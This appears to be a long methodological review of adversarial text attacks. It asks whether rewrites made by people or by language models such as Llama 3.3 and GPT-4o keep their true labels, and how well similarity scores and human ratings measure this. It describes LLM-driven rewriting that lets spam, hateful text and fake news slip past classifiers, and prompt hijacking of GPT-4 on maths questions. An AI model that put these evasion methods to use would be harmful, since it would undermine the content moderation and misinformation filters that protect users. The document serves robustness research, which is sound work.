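Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, tested rewriting that was not limited to single words. The texts were short autobiographical stories. Some writers described real memories, and others invented a story after seeing only a summary of someone else's memory. A classifier labelled each story truthful or deceptive. Llama 3.3 or human participants then had up to ten attempts to reverse the classification while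 keeping the core facts.

Llama made 90.6% of the lies look truthful to the classifier, but only 4.2% of the truths look deceptive. The human attackers succeeded with 52.7% of the lies and 52.2% of the truths. These figures exclude some attacks that the researchers removed, partly because of a check on whether the rewrites were valid.

In the study by Pfründer and colleagues, the label depends on whether the original writer lived through the events, so a rewritten lie is still a lie if it tells the same story. Asking readers for the label would not have worked, because people detect lies barely better than chance. The researchers instead asked 349 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how realistically each text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. Originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and human rewrites 3.15. The researchers then removed the 70 lowest-rated of the 293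 human rewrites, which brought the human average closer to that of the originals. They removed none of Llama's rewrites.

Llama's rewrites seem to have kept the general story, since their average score did not differ significantly from the originals'. But a three-sentence summary leaves out most of the details, so a rewrite can lose or change many of them and still score well. In one published example, the narrator picks up a niece at about 9am and abandons a diet for waffles. Llama's version keeps the niece and the waffles but drops the time and the diet. The check also relied on group averages, so some individual rewrites could have changed the story even if the average was good.

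As a control, the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase the same stories without mentioning deception or a classifier. These paraphrases flipped the classifier's prediction for 35.4% of the lies, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when Llama was trying to fool the classifier. Plain paraphrasing therefore achieved about two-thirds of the attack's first-attempt success rate. Some of those flips may have occurred because the researchers had chosen stories on which the classifier was unusually confident, and its confidence would tend to fall after any change.

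The control counts changed predictions, so it doesn't show how often plain paraphrasing changes a label. Readers did not label complete rewrites by a language model in any of these three studies. Ferrara and colleagues did ask readers for labels in their study of offensive sentences, but the model's rewrites were plain paraphrases, not attempts to fool a classifier.

### The results side by side

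The table gives the results as each study measured them. "Successes" are altered texts that flipped the prediction.

| Study | What altered the text | Task | Texts judged | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | Historical: word swaps by three attacks | Sentiment | 50 per attack | Positive, negative or cannot tell? | Original label: TextFooler 69%, HotFlip 57%, TYC 33%; unaltered texts 86% |
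| Wang and colleagues, AdvGLUE, 2021 | Historical: 14 methods, including word swaps and sentence edits | Five language-understanding tasks | Texts that fooled three models | Which task label? | About 10% had at least four of five votes for the original label |
| Mozes and colleagues, 2021 | Historical: word swaps by people | Sentiment | 170 attacked reviews | How positive, from 1 to 5? | Original label: 58% of successes, 90% of failures |
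| Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2023 | Historical: word swaps by nine attacks | Sentiment | Successes only, with 378 participants | Positive or negative? | Original label: 71.86%; unaltered texts 88.78% |
| Wang and colleagues, LLM-Attack, 2023 | Synonyms from ChatGLM | Sentiment | Successes only, with two evaluators | Which sentiment? | Original label: 89.1%; unaltered texts 90.2% |
| Przybyła and colleagues, 2024 | Small changes taken from language models' rephrasings | Four misinformation tasks | 350 pairs of successes | Which version keeps the meaning better? | TREPAT preferred in 64–75% of clear choices |
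| Pfründer and colleagues, 2026 | Complete rewrites by Llama 3.3 or people | Truthful or deceptive | Best attempts: 278 by Llama, 293 by people | Does it fit the summary, from 1 to 5? | Llama 3.66, people 3.15, unaltered texts 3.56 |

These results can't be meaningfully averaged because the studies measured different things, even the ones on sentiment. The last two rows don't contain a label preservation rate, and AdvGLUE's 10% is the share of texts that passed a strict vote.

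One difference between the studies is how they treat neutral answers. Xu and colleagues counted "cannot tell" separately, Dyrmishi and colleagues made everyone choose a side, and Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an exactly neutral average. These choices can change a result by several percentage points even if readers' opinions stay the same. For example, TextFooler's 69% in the 2020 study becomes 77% if the "cannot tell" answers are left out.

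The choice of texts can matter even more. In the 2021 study, human attackers preserved the label in 58% of successful attacks but in roughly 74% of all attacked reviews, again ignoring the neutral ones. The first figure helps to correct a raw success rate, while the second describes how well the attackers preserved sentiment in general. A paper that reports only one should say which it is.

In the four studies that report TextFooler separately, readers gave the original label to 69%, 78%, 86% and 93% of its texts. Three of these studies also report a comparable rate for unaltered texts. TextFooler's rate was lower by 17 percentage points in the 2020 study, 12 in the LLM-Attack study and 3 in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Readers' errors on unaltered texts therefore explain only part of the variation between studies.

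Text length may explain some of the rest. The Yelp reviews in the 2020 study averaged 34 words, while the 93% comes from IMDb film reviews, which average about 280. In one IMDb review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and the classifier switched to "positive". Readers still gave the review an average of 1.0, the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative. A language model that rewrites the whole review can change those other parts too, so the 93% can't be used to estimate how often its rewrites would keep their label.

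## Are sentiment labels easier to change than topic labels?

Sentiment labels are plausibly easier to change than topic labels, but the evidence is indirect, and the closest comparison based on human readers suggests the opposite. The argument is that a label is more stable when more of the text supports it. The IMDb review in which "dullest" became "neatest" kept its negative label because the rest of the review was still full of complaints. A news story usually has many names and terms that indicate its topic, while a reviewer's verdict may depend on one adjective, a negation or the closing clause. A rewriter that gets one phrase wrong would then change a sentiment label more often than a topic label.

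### Counting the edits

Here are two constructed texts of 25 words each:

- Sports report: "Rovers beat United 2–1 on Saturday after striker Ana Costa scored twice in the second half, lifting the club to third in the league table."
- Film review: "The film opens on a rainy harbour, follows two brothers through a long winter, and ends with a wedding that makes the whole journey worthwhile."

Replacing "worthwhile" with "pointless" makes the review negative. One edit is enough, because almost everything before that word describes the plot.

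Turning the sports report into a business story takes more work. If "director" replaces "striker", the text still describes a match. Changing "scored" to "invested" and "club" to "company" makes it confusing, but it still has a winner and a score. Two more edits make it a business story: "Rovers outbid United on Saturday after director Ana Costa invested twice in the second half, lifting the company to third in the league table." That is five edits in total, and it would have taken more if "second half" and "league table" weren't also used in business reporting.

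Suppose a careless paraphrase spoils each of these cues with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. The review has one cue, so its label changes 20% of the time. The sports report has five, and if readers drop the sports label once at least three are spoiled, its label changes only about 6% of the time. This calculation only covers accidental changes. A rewriter asked for a business story will replace all five cues together, so having five offers little protection.

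Both texts also favor the argument. If a review calls a film dull, clumsy, badly acted and far too long, changing one word won't reverse its sentiment, because the other three criticisms remain. The topic of a headline such as "United agree £40m stadium loan" is unclear even before anyone edits it. The amount of redundant evidence varies from text to text, so a claim about whole tasks can only be true on average.

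### Abuse and sentiment in TCAB

The largest set of human ratings relevant to this question comes from *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of about 1.5 million altered texts that flipped a classifier's prediction. Twelve attacks produced the texts by changing words or characters, and none used a language model to rewrite whole sentences.

Five crowdworkers rated each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5, according to how positive or how toxic it was. Asthana and colleagues then took the median rating. A toxic or positive text kept its label if the median was above 3, and a negative text kept it if the median was below 3. One of the datasets also had neutral texts, which needed a median of exactly 3. The last column of the table gives the results for DeepWordBug, an attack that only misspells words:

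| Dataset | Task | Label kept, all attacks | Label kept, DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change (tweets) | Sentiment | 48.3% | 48% |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | Sentiment | 50.7% | 58% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | Sentiment | 52.4% | 80% |
| Hatebase (tweets) | Abuse | 80.7% | 87% |
| Wikipedia (editors' comments) | Abuse | 81.2% | 84% |
| Civil Comments (comments on news sites) | Abuse | 81.3% | 84% |

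Some published examples fit the argument from redundant evidence very well. In one film review, the critic lists several pleasures but is "nevertheless dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". An attack changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", which reverses the verdict. In an abusive Wikipedia comment, another attack changed "moron" to "moon", and the classifier stopped labeling the comment toxic. But the commenter goes on to call the target a fool with little or no brain, so the comment is still abusive.

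However, the table compares sentiment with abuse and does not cover topics. For abuse, it includes only attacks on toxic comments. Asthana and colleagues did not attack harmless ones, since people rarely want a filter to block a harmless message. A single added insult can make a harmless comment abusive, while an edit has to remove every insult to make an abusive comment harmless. If the researchers had attacked harmless comments as well, the abuse labels might have looked much easier to change.

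The scoring rule makes the gap harder to interpret. A neutral median counts as a lost label, so the results don't distinguish garbled reviews from those whose sentiment was reversed. Careless ratings also affect the two tasks differently. For example, rating every text a 4 would preserve every abuse label and lose every negative sentiment label.

The DeepWordBug results suggest that some of the gap between sentiment and abuse labels comes from the workers and the rating scale. DeepWordBug misspells words, which seldom turns praise into criticism, yet it preserved an average of only 62% of labels across the three sentiment datasets, compared with 85% across the three abuse datasets. This 23-point gap is much of the 31-point gap for all attacks together. Ratings of unaltered texts would show how much of it the workers and the scale explain, but the study doesn't report any.

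IMDb labels also survived at almost the same rate as SST-2 labels, which is odd because IMDb reviews are much longer (231 words on average, compared with 19) and should contain far more redundant evidence. In TCAB, TextFooler preserved only 41% of the IMDb labels, whereas Mozes and colleagues found 93% for the same attack on the same kind of review. Mozes and colleagues left out neutral texts, but this could explain the whole difference only if more than half of the TextFooler reviews in TCAB had a neutral median. TCAB is good evidence that attacks often damage sentiment labels, but its 31-point gap is a poor estimate of how much more fragile they are.

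### Comparing topics with sentiment

A direct test of the claim would have people label both news stories and reviews after a language model had attacked them. Kassem and Saad (2024) came close in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*. Their method, TPRL, trains the language model FLAN-T5 to paraphrase texts in ways that lower a classifier's confidence in the right label. It also rewards paraphrases that another model judges to imply the original and follow from it. They ran TPRL on film reviews, news topics, hate speech and offensive tweets, but asked people about the labels of film reviews only.

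Three annotators voted on whether each altered review had the same sentiment as the original. It did in 72% of 36 texts from TPRL, compared with 51.5% of 33 texts and 32.2% of 31 texts from two older attacks that also rewrite sentences. The samples are small, but the 40-point spread within this one task is wider than the gap between abuse and sentiment in TCAB, so the choice of rewriter may matter at least as much as the choice of task.

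Kassem and Saad give automatic scores for each task, and these are not consistently higher or lower for news than for reviews. SCPN, one of the older attacks, rewrites a sentence to fit a grammatical template. Against BERT, its average score for mutual implication was 73 out of 100 on SST-2, 84 on SST-5 and 81 on AG News. SST-5 also consists of sentences from film reviews, but with five sentiment labels. AG News is a collection of news stories sorted into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The score measures meaning in general and would not show whether the label had stayed the same.

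Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, tested a word-substitution attack called GAversary on film reviews and news stories. The attack evolves combinations of replacement words, keeping those that bring the classifier closest to a different answer. BERT's accuracy fell from 84% to 20% on the reviews, but only from 95% to 73% on the news stories, which came from AG News. On average, the attack changed four or five words per text, about a fifth of a 20-word review and an eighth of a 43-word news story.

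There are two possible reasons for this pattern. The evidence for topic may be redundant, so that the classifier still had enough other words to rely on, or more of the changed predictions on reviews may have been correct because rewriting had reversed the verdict. Nobody rated the labels, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

The published AG News examples show how an attack can alter a story without changing its topic. In a report about a law on space tourism, GAversary replaced "Congress" with "Senate" and "final frontier" with "ultimate frontier". A rival attack changed the day of the vote from Wednesday to Thursday, which makes the story inaccurate but doesn't change what it is about.

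*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about how well models judge labels, reports human labels for both kinds of text. Five language models each used two methods to write counterfactual examples. For each of the ten combinations, readers labelled 45 rewrites from AG News and 45 from SST-2. Across the combinations, they gave a new label to 62–87% of the news stories and 42–73% of the reviews. The averages were 75% and 58%, and the news figure was higher in nine of the ten combinations.

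Topics appeared easier to change than sentiment, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because AG News has four labels and SST-2 has two. A reader who guessed at random would give a new label to 75% of the news stories and 50% of the reviews. The readers weren't all guessing, since their agreement was well above chance (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but a careless answer is still more likely to look like a changed topic than a changed sentiment. The models could also change a story's topic to any of three others, but a review's sentiment to only one other.

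These models' task was to change the label, as when someone asks for a business story and all five cues change together. Wang and colleagues therefore provide evidence against the idea that topic labels resist deliberate change. Their results are much weaker evidence about accidental changes during paraphrasing. Attacks fall between the two, because the attacker asks the model to keep the meaning but get a different classification. For such attacks, the claim that topic labels survive better than sentiment labels rests on indirect evidence.

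### Where topics overlap

The names and terms in an AG News story often point to different categories, but the argument from redundant evidence also depends on them all pointing to one. For example, a story about a law on space tourism could go under Science/Technology, Business or World.

Tests on unaltered texts in *Truth or Twist?* suggest that this is a general problem. The language model Qwen2.5-72B, given only the category names, scored 78 out of 100 on AG News and 94 on SST-2. BERT, which had trained on examples from each dataset, scored 95 and 92. Labeling AG News "correctly" therefore seems to depend largely on knowing how its compilers sorted borderline stories. A reader with little more than the category names may disagree with the recorded topic even before an attack alters the text.

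A rewrite can exploit the overlap between topics. One AG News story, labeled Science/Technology, reports that Wiltshire Police had warned about phishing after a scam email targeted the head of its fraud squad. In the rewrite, the target is Manchester United's ticketing director, and the club warns its supporters. The paper labels the rewrite Sports, but the story is still about an email scam, and a reader could reasonably keep it under Science/Technology.

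Sometimes a topic depends on one word. One story in the GAversary study is about Greece beaming after the success of the "Games" and whether this will raise the country's standing in Europe. Two rival attacks changed "Games" to "time", which removed the only direct reference to a sporting event. A reader who had labeled the story Sports would then have little reason to keep that label.

The best example of a muddled topic comes from a baseball report in which the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 batters as the Arizona Diamondbacks beat the New York Mets 2–0. A Llama model replaced three words and added two phrases to change the topic to business. The rewrite keeps the player, both teams and the score, but Johnson now strikes out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters", the losing streak is in the stock market, and the National League has become the "National Exchange".

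A second model, acting as a judge, first reasoned that the story must be about sport because Johnson is a well-known pitcher, then chose business. Wang and colleagues suggest that people could also choose either label, since those who recognise Johnson may ignore the financial terms, while others may be misled by them. The paper gives no readers' votes for the story, so this is conjecture.

Changing one word reversed the sentiment of the constructed film review, whereas five edits here made the topic doubtful without clearly replacing it. When several parts of a text point to the same label, some edits that would otherwise change the label may therefore only make it ambiguous. A study would miss this ambiguity if it made readers choose one category.

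### The same rewrite can change one label and keep another

Whether a rewrite is valid depends on the task, as with the fake COVID-19 story that Llama turned into an upbeat tip. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) show this more clearly in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. They had a language model rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone and told it not to change any facts. They wanted the rewrites to change the sentiment label but not the veracity label (real or fake).

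A misinformation expert compared 30 of the rewrites with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral rewrites preserved the facts, but only seven of the negative ones did, mostly because the model had altered quotations. Ten articles per tone is a small sample, and only one person checked them.

The neutral rewrites were also the most effective at hiding fake news. Before rewriting, Llama 3.1, used as the detector, correctly identified 22 of the 45 fake articles in one test set. It labeled 10 of those 22 as real after neutral rewriting, compared with 4 after positive and 2 after negative rewriting. If the rewrites generally preserved the facts, as they did in the expert's sample, most of these changed predictions are errors. A sentiment classifier that changed its answer from "negative" to "neutral" on the same rewrites would be correct.

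The negative rewrites are less reliable tests of a fake-news detector, especially when the original is true. One invented quotation can make a true article false, while a fake article usually stays fake until every false claim is removed. In their main test, Tahmasebi and colleagues made real articles negative and fake articles positive. The score of one detector, RoBERTa, fell from 81 to 60 on PolitiFact, a set of mainly political news. Some of that drop may come from real articles that the rewriter made false, for which "fake" could be the correct label.

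### Labels that depend on facts outside the text

Readers with enough background knowledge to understand a text can judge its sentiment and topic from the text alone, but not its veracity. A calm, well-written article may be false even if readers believe it, and so could the autobiographical stories in the deception study by Pfründer and colleagues.

Authorship also depends on facts outside the text, but rewriting affects it differently. Suppose a person writes, "Shameful! Mayor Lund has secretly sold our beloved library to a casino," and the library has not been sold. A language model rewrites this as "Mayor Lund has sold the city library to a casino in a private deal." The effect on the label depends on the task:

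| Task | Original | Rewrite | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Negative | Neutral | Changed |
| News topic | Local politics | Local politics | Kept |
| Veracity | False | False | Kept |
| Human or machine wording | Human | Machine | Changed |

The last row would be the same even if the paraphrase were perfect. When a language model rewrites a human text, the label changes if the task is to identify who or what produced the wording, and a detector that answers "machine" is correct. But if the task is to identify who made the original claim, the label is still the person. If a dataset has an "author" label that isn't defined as one or the other, the true label of every such rewrite is undefined.

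A language model could turn a machine-written review from praise into condemnation without changing its authorship label, because the wording would still come from a machine. Checking the meaning would reject this rewrite, but would accept a model's faithful paraphrase of a human-written text, even though the authorship label had changed. Readers can't determine authorship from the words alone, so the researchers need a record of who or what wrote each version.

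## Can a similarity score tell a paraphrase from a changed label?

Asking people to label every rewrite is slow, so many attacks instead discard rewrites whose similarity score falls below a set limit, as PromptAttack's filter does. The usual scores depend mostly on whether two texts share words and a subject. A rewrite can share both with the original and still have the opposite label, or keep the label while changing most of the words, so these scores don't reliably separate paraphrases from rewrites that change the label.

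### How the scores are computed

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The similarity of two sentences is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u · v / (|u| |v|), where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |u| is the length of u. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Most of the older attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), from 2018, to turn text into vectors.

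An encoder represents the whole sentence in one vector, including its subject, its tone and any negation. How much a reversed verdict lowers the cosine similarity therefore depends on the encoder's training. Chiang and Lee (2022) point out in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that most encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

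BERTScore compares the texts word by word. BERT gives each word a vector that also depends on the words around it. For each word in the rewrite, BERTScore takes the highest cosine similarity with any word in the original, and the average of these is the precision P. Doing the same for each word in the original gives the recall R. The overall score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if P and R are both high.

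A rewrite that reverses a review's meaning can score higher than a faithful one, as this example with invented word scores shows. The review "The film is slow and never earns its ending" has nine words. If "fully" replaces "never", the eight unchanged words might match at 0.98 and the new one at 0.50, which gives an average of (8 × 0.98 + 0.50) / 9 = 0.93. The faithful rewrite "The film drags, and its ending feels unearned" might score only 0.85, because "slow" has to match "drags" and "never earns" has to match "feels unearned". A limit of 0.92, about the lowest PromptAttack used, would accept the reversed review and reject the faithful one.

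In a 200-word review, the same swap would give a similarity score of 0.98. Some attacks, including TextFooler, therefore encode only a window of 15 words around each swap. This helps when the two texts line up word for word, which they don't after a full rewrite.

### Two real pairs

*From Insight to Exploit* reports scores for both kinds of error. In one pair of sentences, the first describes a project as "a complete success, exceeding all expectations" and the second describes it as "a complete failure, falling short of all expectations". The other pair comes from an attack on a spam filter. The original text message announces important customer-service news and gives a number to call. The rewrite keeps the number but adds a change to the recipient's monthly subscription that the original never mentioned.

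| Pair | Meaning | USE cosine | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project succeeds / project fails | Opposite | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Spam message / looser spam message | Different details, same purpose | 0.29 | 0.83 |

On either score, any threshold low enough to accept the spam rewrite also accepts the reversed project report. The spam example is the weaker of the two because the claim that the rewrite is still spam comes from the researchers who made it. A reader might take the rewrite for a routine billing notice.

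### Antonyms and synonyms

Chiang and Lee tested the cosine on many more texts. They started with news stories from AG News that TextFooler had attacked, and went back to the positions where it had swapped words. At between one and ten of these positions, they put in words of a single type, then measured the USE cosine with the original. They repeated this for six types:

- synonyms that fit the word's sense in the sentence
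- synonyms of another sense of the word, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it"
- other forms of the same word, such as a different tense
- antonyms
- random common words
- random rare words

Replacing a word with another form of itself gave the highest similarity scores. Antonyms scored almost the same as synonyms, whether or not the synonym fitted the sentence. Even replacements with random common words averaged above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their minimum score at around 0.85 or lower. Scores for the six types of replacement overlapped so much that no minimum could separate good replacements from bad ones. Other encoders gave similar results.

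This is a test of meaning, but AG News labels are topics, which often stay the same when the meaning changes. A high score for an antonym therefore isn't always a mistake about the label. Failing to detect antonyms would be a bigger problem on a sentiment task.

Chiang and Lee also collected the similarity limits that different attacks use, which help explain some of the human results. CLARE accepts any cosine above 0.7, which is lower than the average for random common words. BAE has a higher minimum, 0.936, but it compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. If two changes in a row each score 0.936 over the same stretch of text, the similarity to the original can be as low as 0.75. Dyrmishi and colleagues found far more disagreement about the labels of texts from these two attacks than about those of unaltered texts.

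Similarity between single words is better at detecting antonyms. TextFooler and some other attacks compare words in a "counter-fitted" space, which was built to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. When Chiang and Lee used it to separate fitting synonyms from antonyms, it scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.63 at separating fitting synonyms from synonyms of the wrong sense. The method also requires knowing which word replaced which, so it doesn't work on a full rewrite.

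### Raising the limit

If the limits are too lenient, they can be raised until people agree that the meaning survives, as Morris and colleagues did for TextFooler. They showed people each original beside its altered version. For each pair, ten people rated how strongly they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers counted the meaning as preserved if the average was 4 or more, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28.

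Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two sentences are tend to give high ratings to sentences that share many words, even when the meanings differ. A survey that asks about similarity can therefore repeat the error of the automatic score.

Using people's answers, the researchers raised the minimum cosine between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.90 and set the minimum between sentences at 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4 on all three sentiment datasets, and the attack all but stopped working:

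| Dataset | Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | Sentiment | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (film-review sentences) | Sentiment | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Inference | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | Inference | 95.1% | 14.8% |

A strict limit rejects good rewrites along with bad ones, so the fall of 71 to 88 percentage points doesn't mean that this many successes had changed labels. One critic called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just". Many readers would find the new verdict kinder, so the strict version was right to reject it. But the strict version also found no acceptable attack on a review that called a film "passable", which TextFooler had changed to "presentable". That swap is clumsy, but it barely changes the reviewer's opinion.

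Morris and colleagues then removed the new checks one at a time. Without the word check, attack success rose again to between 53% and 87%. Without the sentence check, it rose to between 23% and 45%. Removing the grammar checker raised it by less than two points. Most of the extra strictness therefore came from the word check, which can't be used on a full rewrite. The sentence limit of 0.98 doesn't transfer easily either, because the researchers measured it with an encoder other than USE, and a faithful paraphrase with new wording would seldom reach it.

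Some attacks still succeeded under the strict limits. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched BERT's answer from negative to positive. Both versions give the reader the same advice, so this is a real error by the classifier. The change also fits the finding that other forms of the same word score highest. A strict limit allows few other kinds of edit, so a low success rate under it mainly shows that the classifier withstands very small edits.

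### When the similarity model makes the mistake

A similarity score comes from a model, which can be wrong. Morris (2020) argues in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that some apparent errors by the victim classifier are really errors by the similarity model. He calls these second-order adversarial examples.

His main example comes from an inference task. The premise is that two bearded men sit side by side, and the classifier correctly labels "Two men are sitting down" as following from it. When that sentence is edited to "Two women are standing down", the classifier labels it a contradiction of the premise, which is also correct. But the USE cosine between the two versions is 0.93, so an attack with a typical similarity limit would record a success.

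Morris searched for such cases by swapping at least three words for antonyms while keeping the similarity above a limit. An ordinary synonym attack, tested over the same range of limits, succeeded more than twice as often at any given limit, so he infers that most adversarial examples are probably real errors by the classifier. USE was better than BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, although BERTScore does better than sentence encoders on a collection of deceptive paraphrases.

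Most successes may be less sound than this suggests, for two reasons. Morris counted synonym swaps as valid, and took his synonyms from WordNet, a thesaurus that lists all the senses of a word. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps by another attack that uses WordNet, and found that 75% were synonyms of the wrong sense and only 20% fitted the sentence. Morris's antonym search was also narrow. It missed reversals that take only one word, and all those a language model can produce by adding a hedge or dropping a clause.

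Replacing three words with their antonyms may still leave the label unchanged, as in one of his film reviews. The critic concedes that a film "may please those who love" loud pop songs, but says that young science fiction fans will walk out in disgust. The edit changes "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old". The USE cosine is 0.92 and the meaning has clearly changed, but the critic still predicts that science fiction fans will walk out in disgust. The classifier still labeled the review "negative", and most readers would agree.

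### Why no limit works

A better encoder could reduce these errors, and the encoders in these tests are now old. But there is also a general argument, from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They worked on images, though their definition covers any measure of distance. A distance is aligned with the oracle O if, for every input x, every x₁ with the same true label and every x₂ with a different one:

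dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

For text, this means that every text with the original's label must be closer to the original than any text with a different label. A similarity score would have to rank the texts by that closeness, with the closest scoring highest.

Suppose this fails for one review. The reversed version x₂ is at a distance of 0.07 and the faithful rewrite x₁ is at 0.15, as in the invented BERTScore example. No limit then accepts the faithful rewrite and rejects the reversed version. A limit of 0.15 or more accepts both, a limit of at least 0.07 but below 0.15 accepts only the reversed version, and a limit below 0.07 rejects both.

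The definition requires an aligned distance to put "The acting is wooden", from a negative review of some other film, closer to "The film is slow and never earns its ending" than the version with "fully" is. Such a distance would measure the label and little of the meaning. An attack needs less, because it only has to compare rewrites of the same text. But in the example with the two rewrites, the similarity score fails even this easier test.

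Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given one labeled text from each class, a new text must be closest to the one that shares its label, so finding the nearest one always gives the correct label. Anyone with such a distance could use it to grade the victim classifier directly. The proof shows only that a perfect distance is hard to build, so an imperfect score may still be useful for discarding obvious failures.

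A rewrite can change a text's label for one task but not for another. For example, rewriting a fake news story in a neutral tone can change its sentiment label while the story remains fake. USE and BERTScore take only the two texts as input, so they give the pair the same score in both tasks, and that score cannot be right for both.

Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues show that a poorly chosen distance measure can rate two images as close even when people label them differently. They changed images of handwritten digits within a fixed limit until people read a different digit, for example turning a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its original, correct answer for 87% of test images under any change within the limit. On images that the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it usually kept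 the original answer, as guaranteed, after the digit had changed.

### Similarity collapse

Similarity collapse is a sharp fall in the similarity between originals and rewrites as an attack is pushed to succeed more often. It is a good reason to read the rewrites, because the label is more likely to have changed when the text has moved far from the original. But neither a collapse nor a steady average proves whether the labels have changed.

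A rewriter might initially produce 100 faithful paraphrases with an average similarity of 0.80. After some optimisation, it might produce long, chatty versions that average 0.50 without changing any labels. Or it might produce 50 one-word edits that reverse the label, scoring 0.95, and 50 loose but faithful paraphrases, scoring 0.65. The average would still be 0.80, although half the labels had changed. A chart of all the scores would reveal the two groups, but a researcher who then discarded the low-scoring group would keep only the texts whose labels had changed.

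*From Insight to Exploit* shows how much the picture depends on the choice of score. Its main attack, DyDec, uses one language model in several roles. The model explains why the victim classifier gave its answer, writes an instruction based on that explanation, and rewrites the text accordingly. It then scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the prediction hasn't flipped or the score is too low, the attack tries again, for up to eight rounds. These are the average similarities of the rewrites, by the model that produced them:

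| Task | GPT-4o: USE cosine | GPT-4o: own score (1–10) | Llama 3 70B: USE cosine | Llama 3 70B: own score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 0.50 | 7.7 | 0.43 | 6.9 |
| Hate speech | 0.52 | 8.6 | 0.10 | 7.7 |
| Toxic comments | 0.46 | 7.6 | 0.27 | 7.7 |
| Fake news | 0.65 | 8.3 | 0.69 | 8.0 |

By cosine similarity, Llama's hate-speech rewrites look almost unrelated to the originals, but Llama rated them about as similar to their originals as its rewrites of toxic comments were to theirs. The researchers say Llama tends to add a lot of text, which would lower the cosine similarity whether or not the label changed. The averages also cover only finished rewrites, so they don't show whether similarity fell as the attack went on.

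A language model's similarity score avoids at least one of the earlier mistakes. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the successful and failed projects at 1 out of 10. But the researchers found other problems when they read the rewrites. In StaDec, a simpler version of the attack, Llama gave high scores to many spam rewrites that contained only fragments of the original. Some fake-news rewrites scored well despite adding fictional scenarios, and rewrites of hateful and toxic texts were often less aggressive than the originals.

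One offensive tweet rates a woman out of ten and calls her a "bitch". DyDec's instruction was to keep the meaning but remove the offensive language. The rewrite keeps the rating and calls her "this person". It is close in meaning to the original, but the task is to detect hateful or offensive speech, and the insult was the clearest reason for the label. Readers might still find the rating demeaning, so the rewrite's label could be ambiguous. In a fake-news example, the claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a loan guarantee is changed to say that he "supported" it. Only the verb phrase has changed, but a fact-checker would have to check a different claim.

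The researchers describe DyDec's minimum score as a "knob" that trades attack success against closeness to the original text. Raising it from 5 to 7 cut Llama's success on spam messages from 62.9% to 40.6%, and GPT-4o's on fake news from 70.9% to 59.5%. Elsewhere the effect was small. GPT-4o's success on spam and hate speech rose by two or three points, which the researchers attribute to random variation, and Llama's success on fake news was 100% at both settings. A higher minimum doesn't always make the attack much harder, and nobody checked whether it preserved more labels.

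### When the floor becomes the target

A minimum similarity is meant to keep rewrites close to the original, but an attack can also use it to measure how much more it may change the text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built this into their search in *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*. They attack language models that answer questions and solve maths problems, so each input has a correct answer instead of a label.

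Their program hides the verbs and plural nouns in a question and uses BERT to produce a ranked list of replacements. At the end of each clause, it compares the new text with the original. If the similarity has differed from 0.80 by more than 0.15 at three checks in a row, the program adjusts its choice of words. It moves 50 places up the list, towards words that should fit better, when the similarity is too low, and 50 places down, to increase the deviation, when it is too high.

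The rule pulls the similarity towards 0.80 from both sides, so a level average is a result of the settings and would look much the same whether or not the correct answers had survived. Zhang and colleagues plot the similarity as the program builds its questions and conclude that the drift is under control, but the plot is evidence only about the score.

With the feedback, the attack succeeded against GPT-4 on 90.9% of the questions that the model had originally answered correctly in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The rate was 36.4% when the program always took the middle word on the list. Both rates have a small base, because GPT-4 had to answer without showing its working and got only 27.5% of the original problems right. Lowering the floor to 0.3 reduced the attack's success against all four models tested, so allowing more change doesn't always help an attacker.

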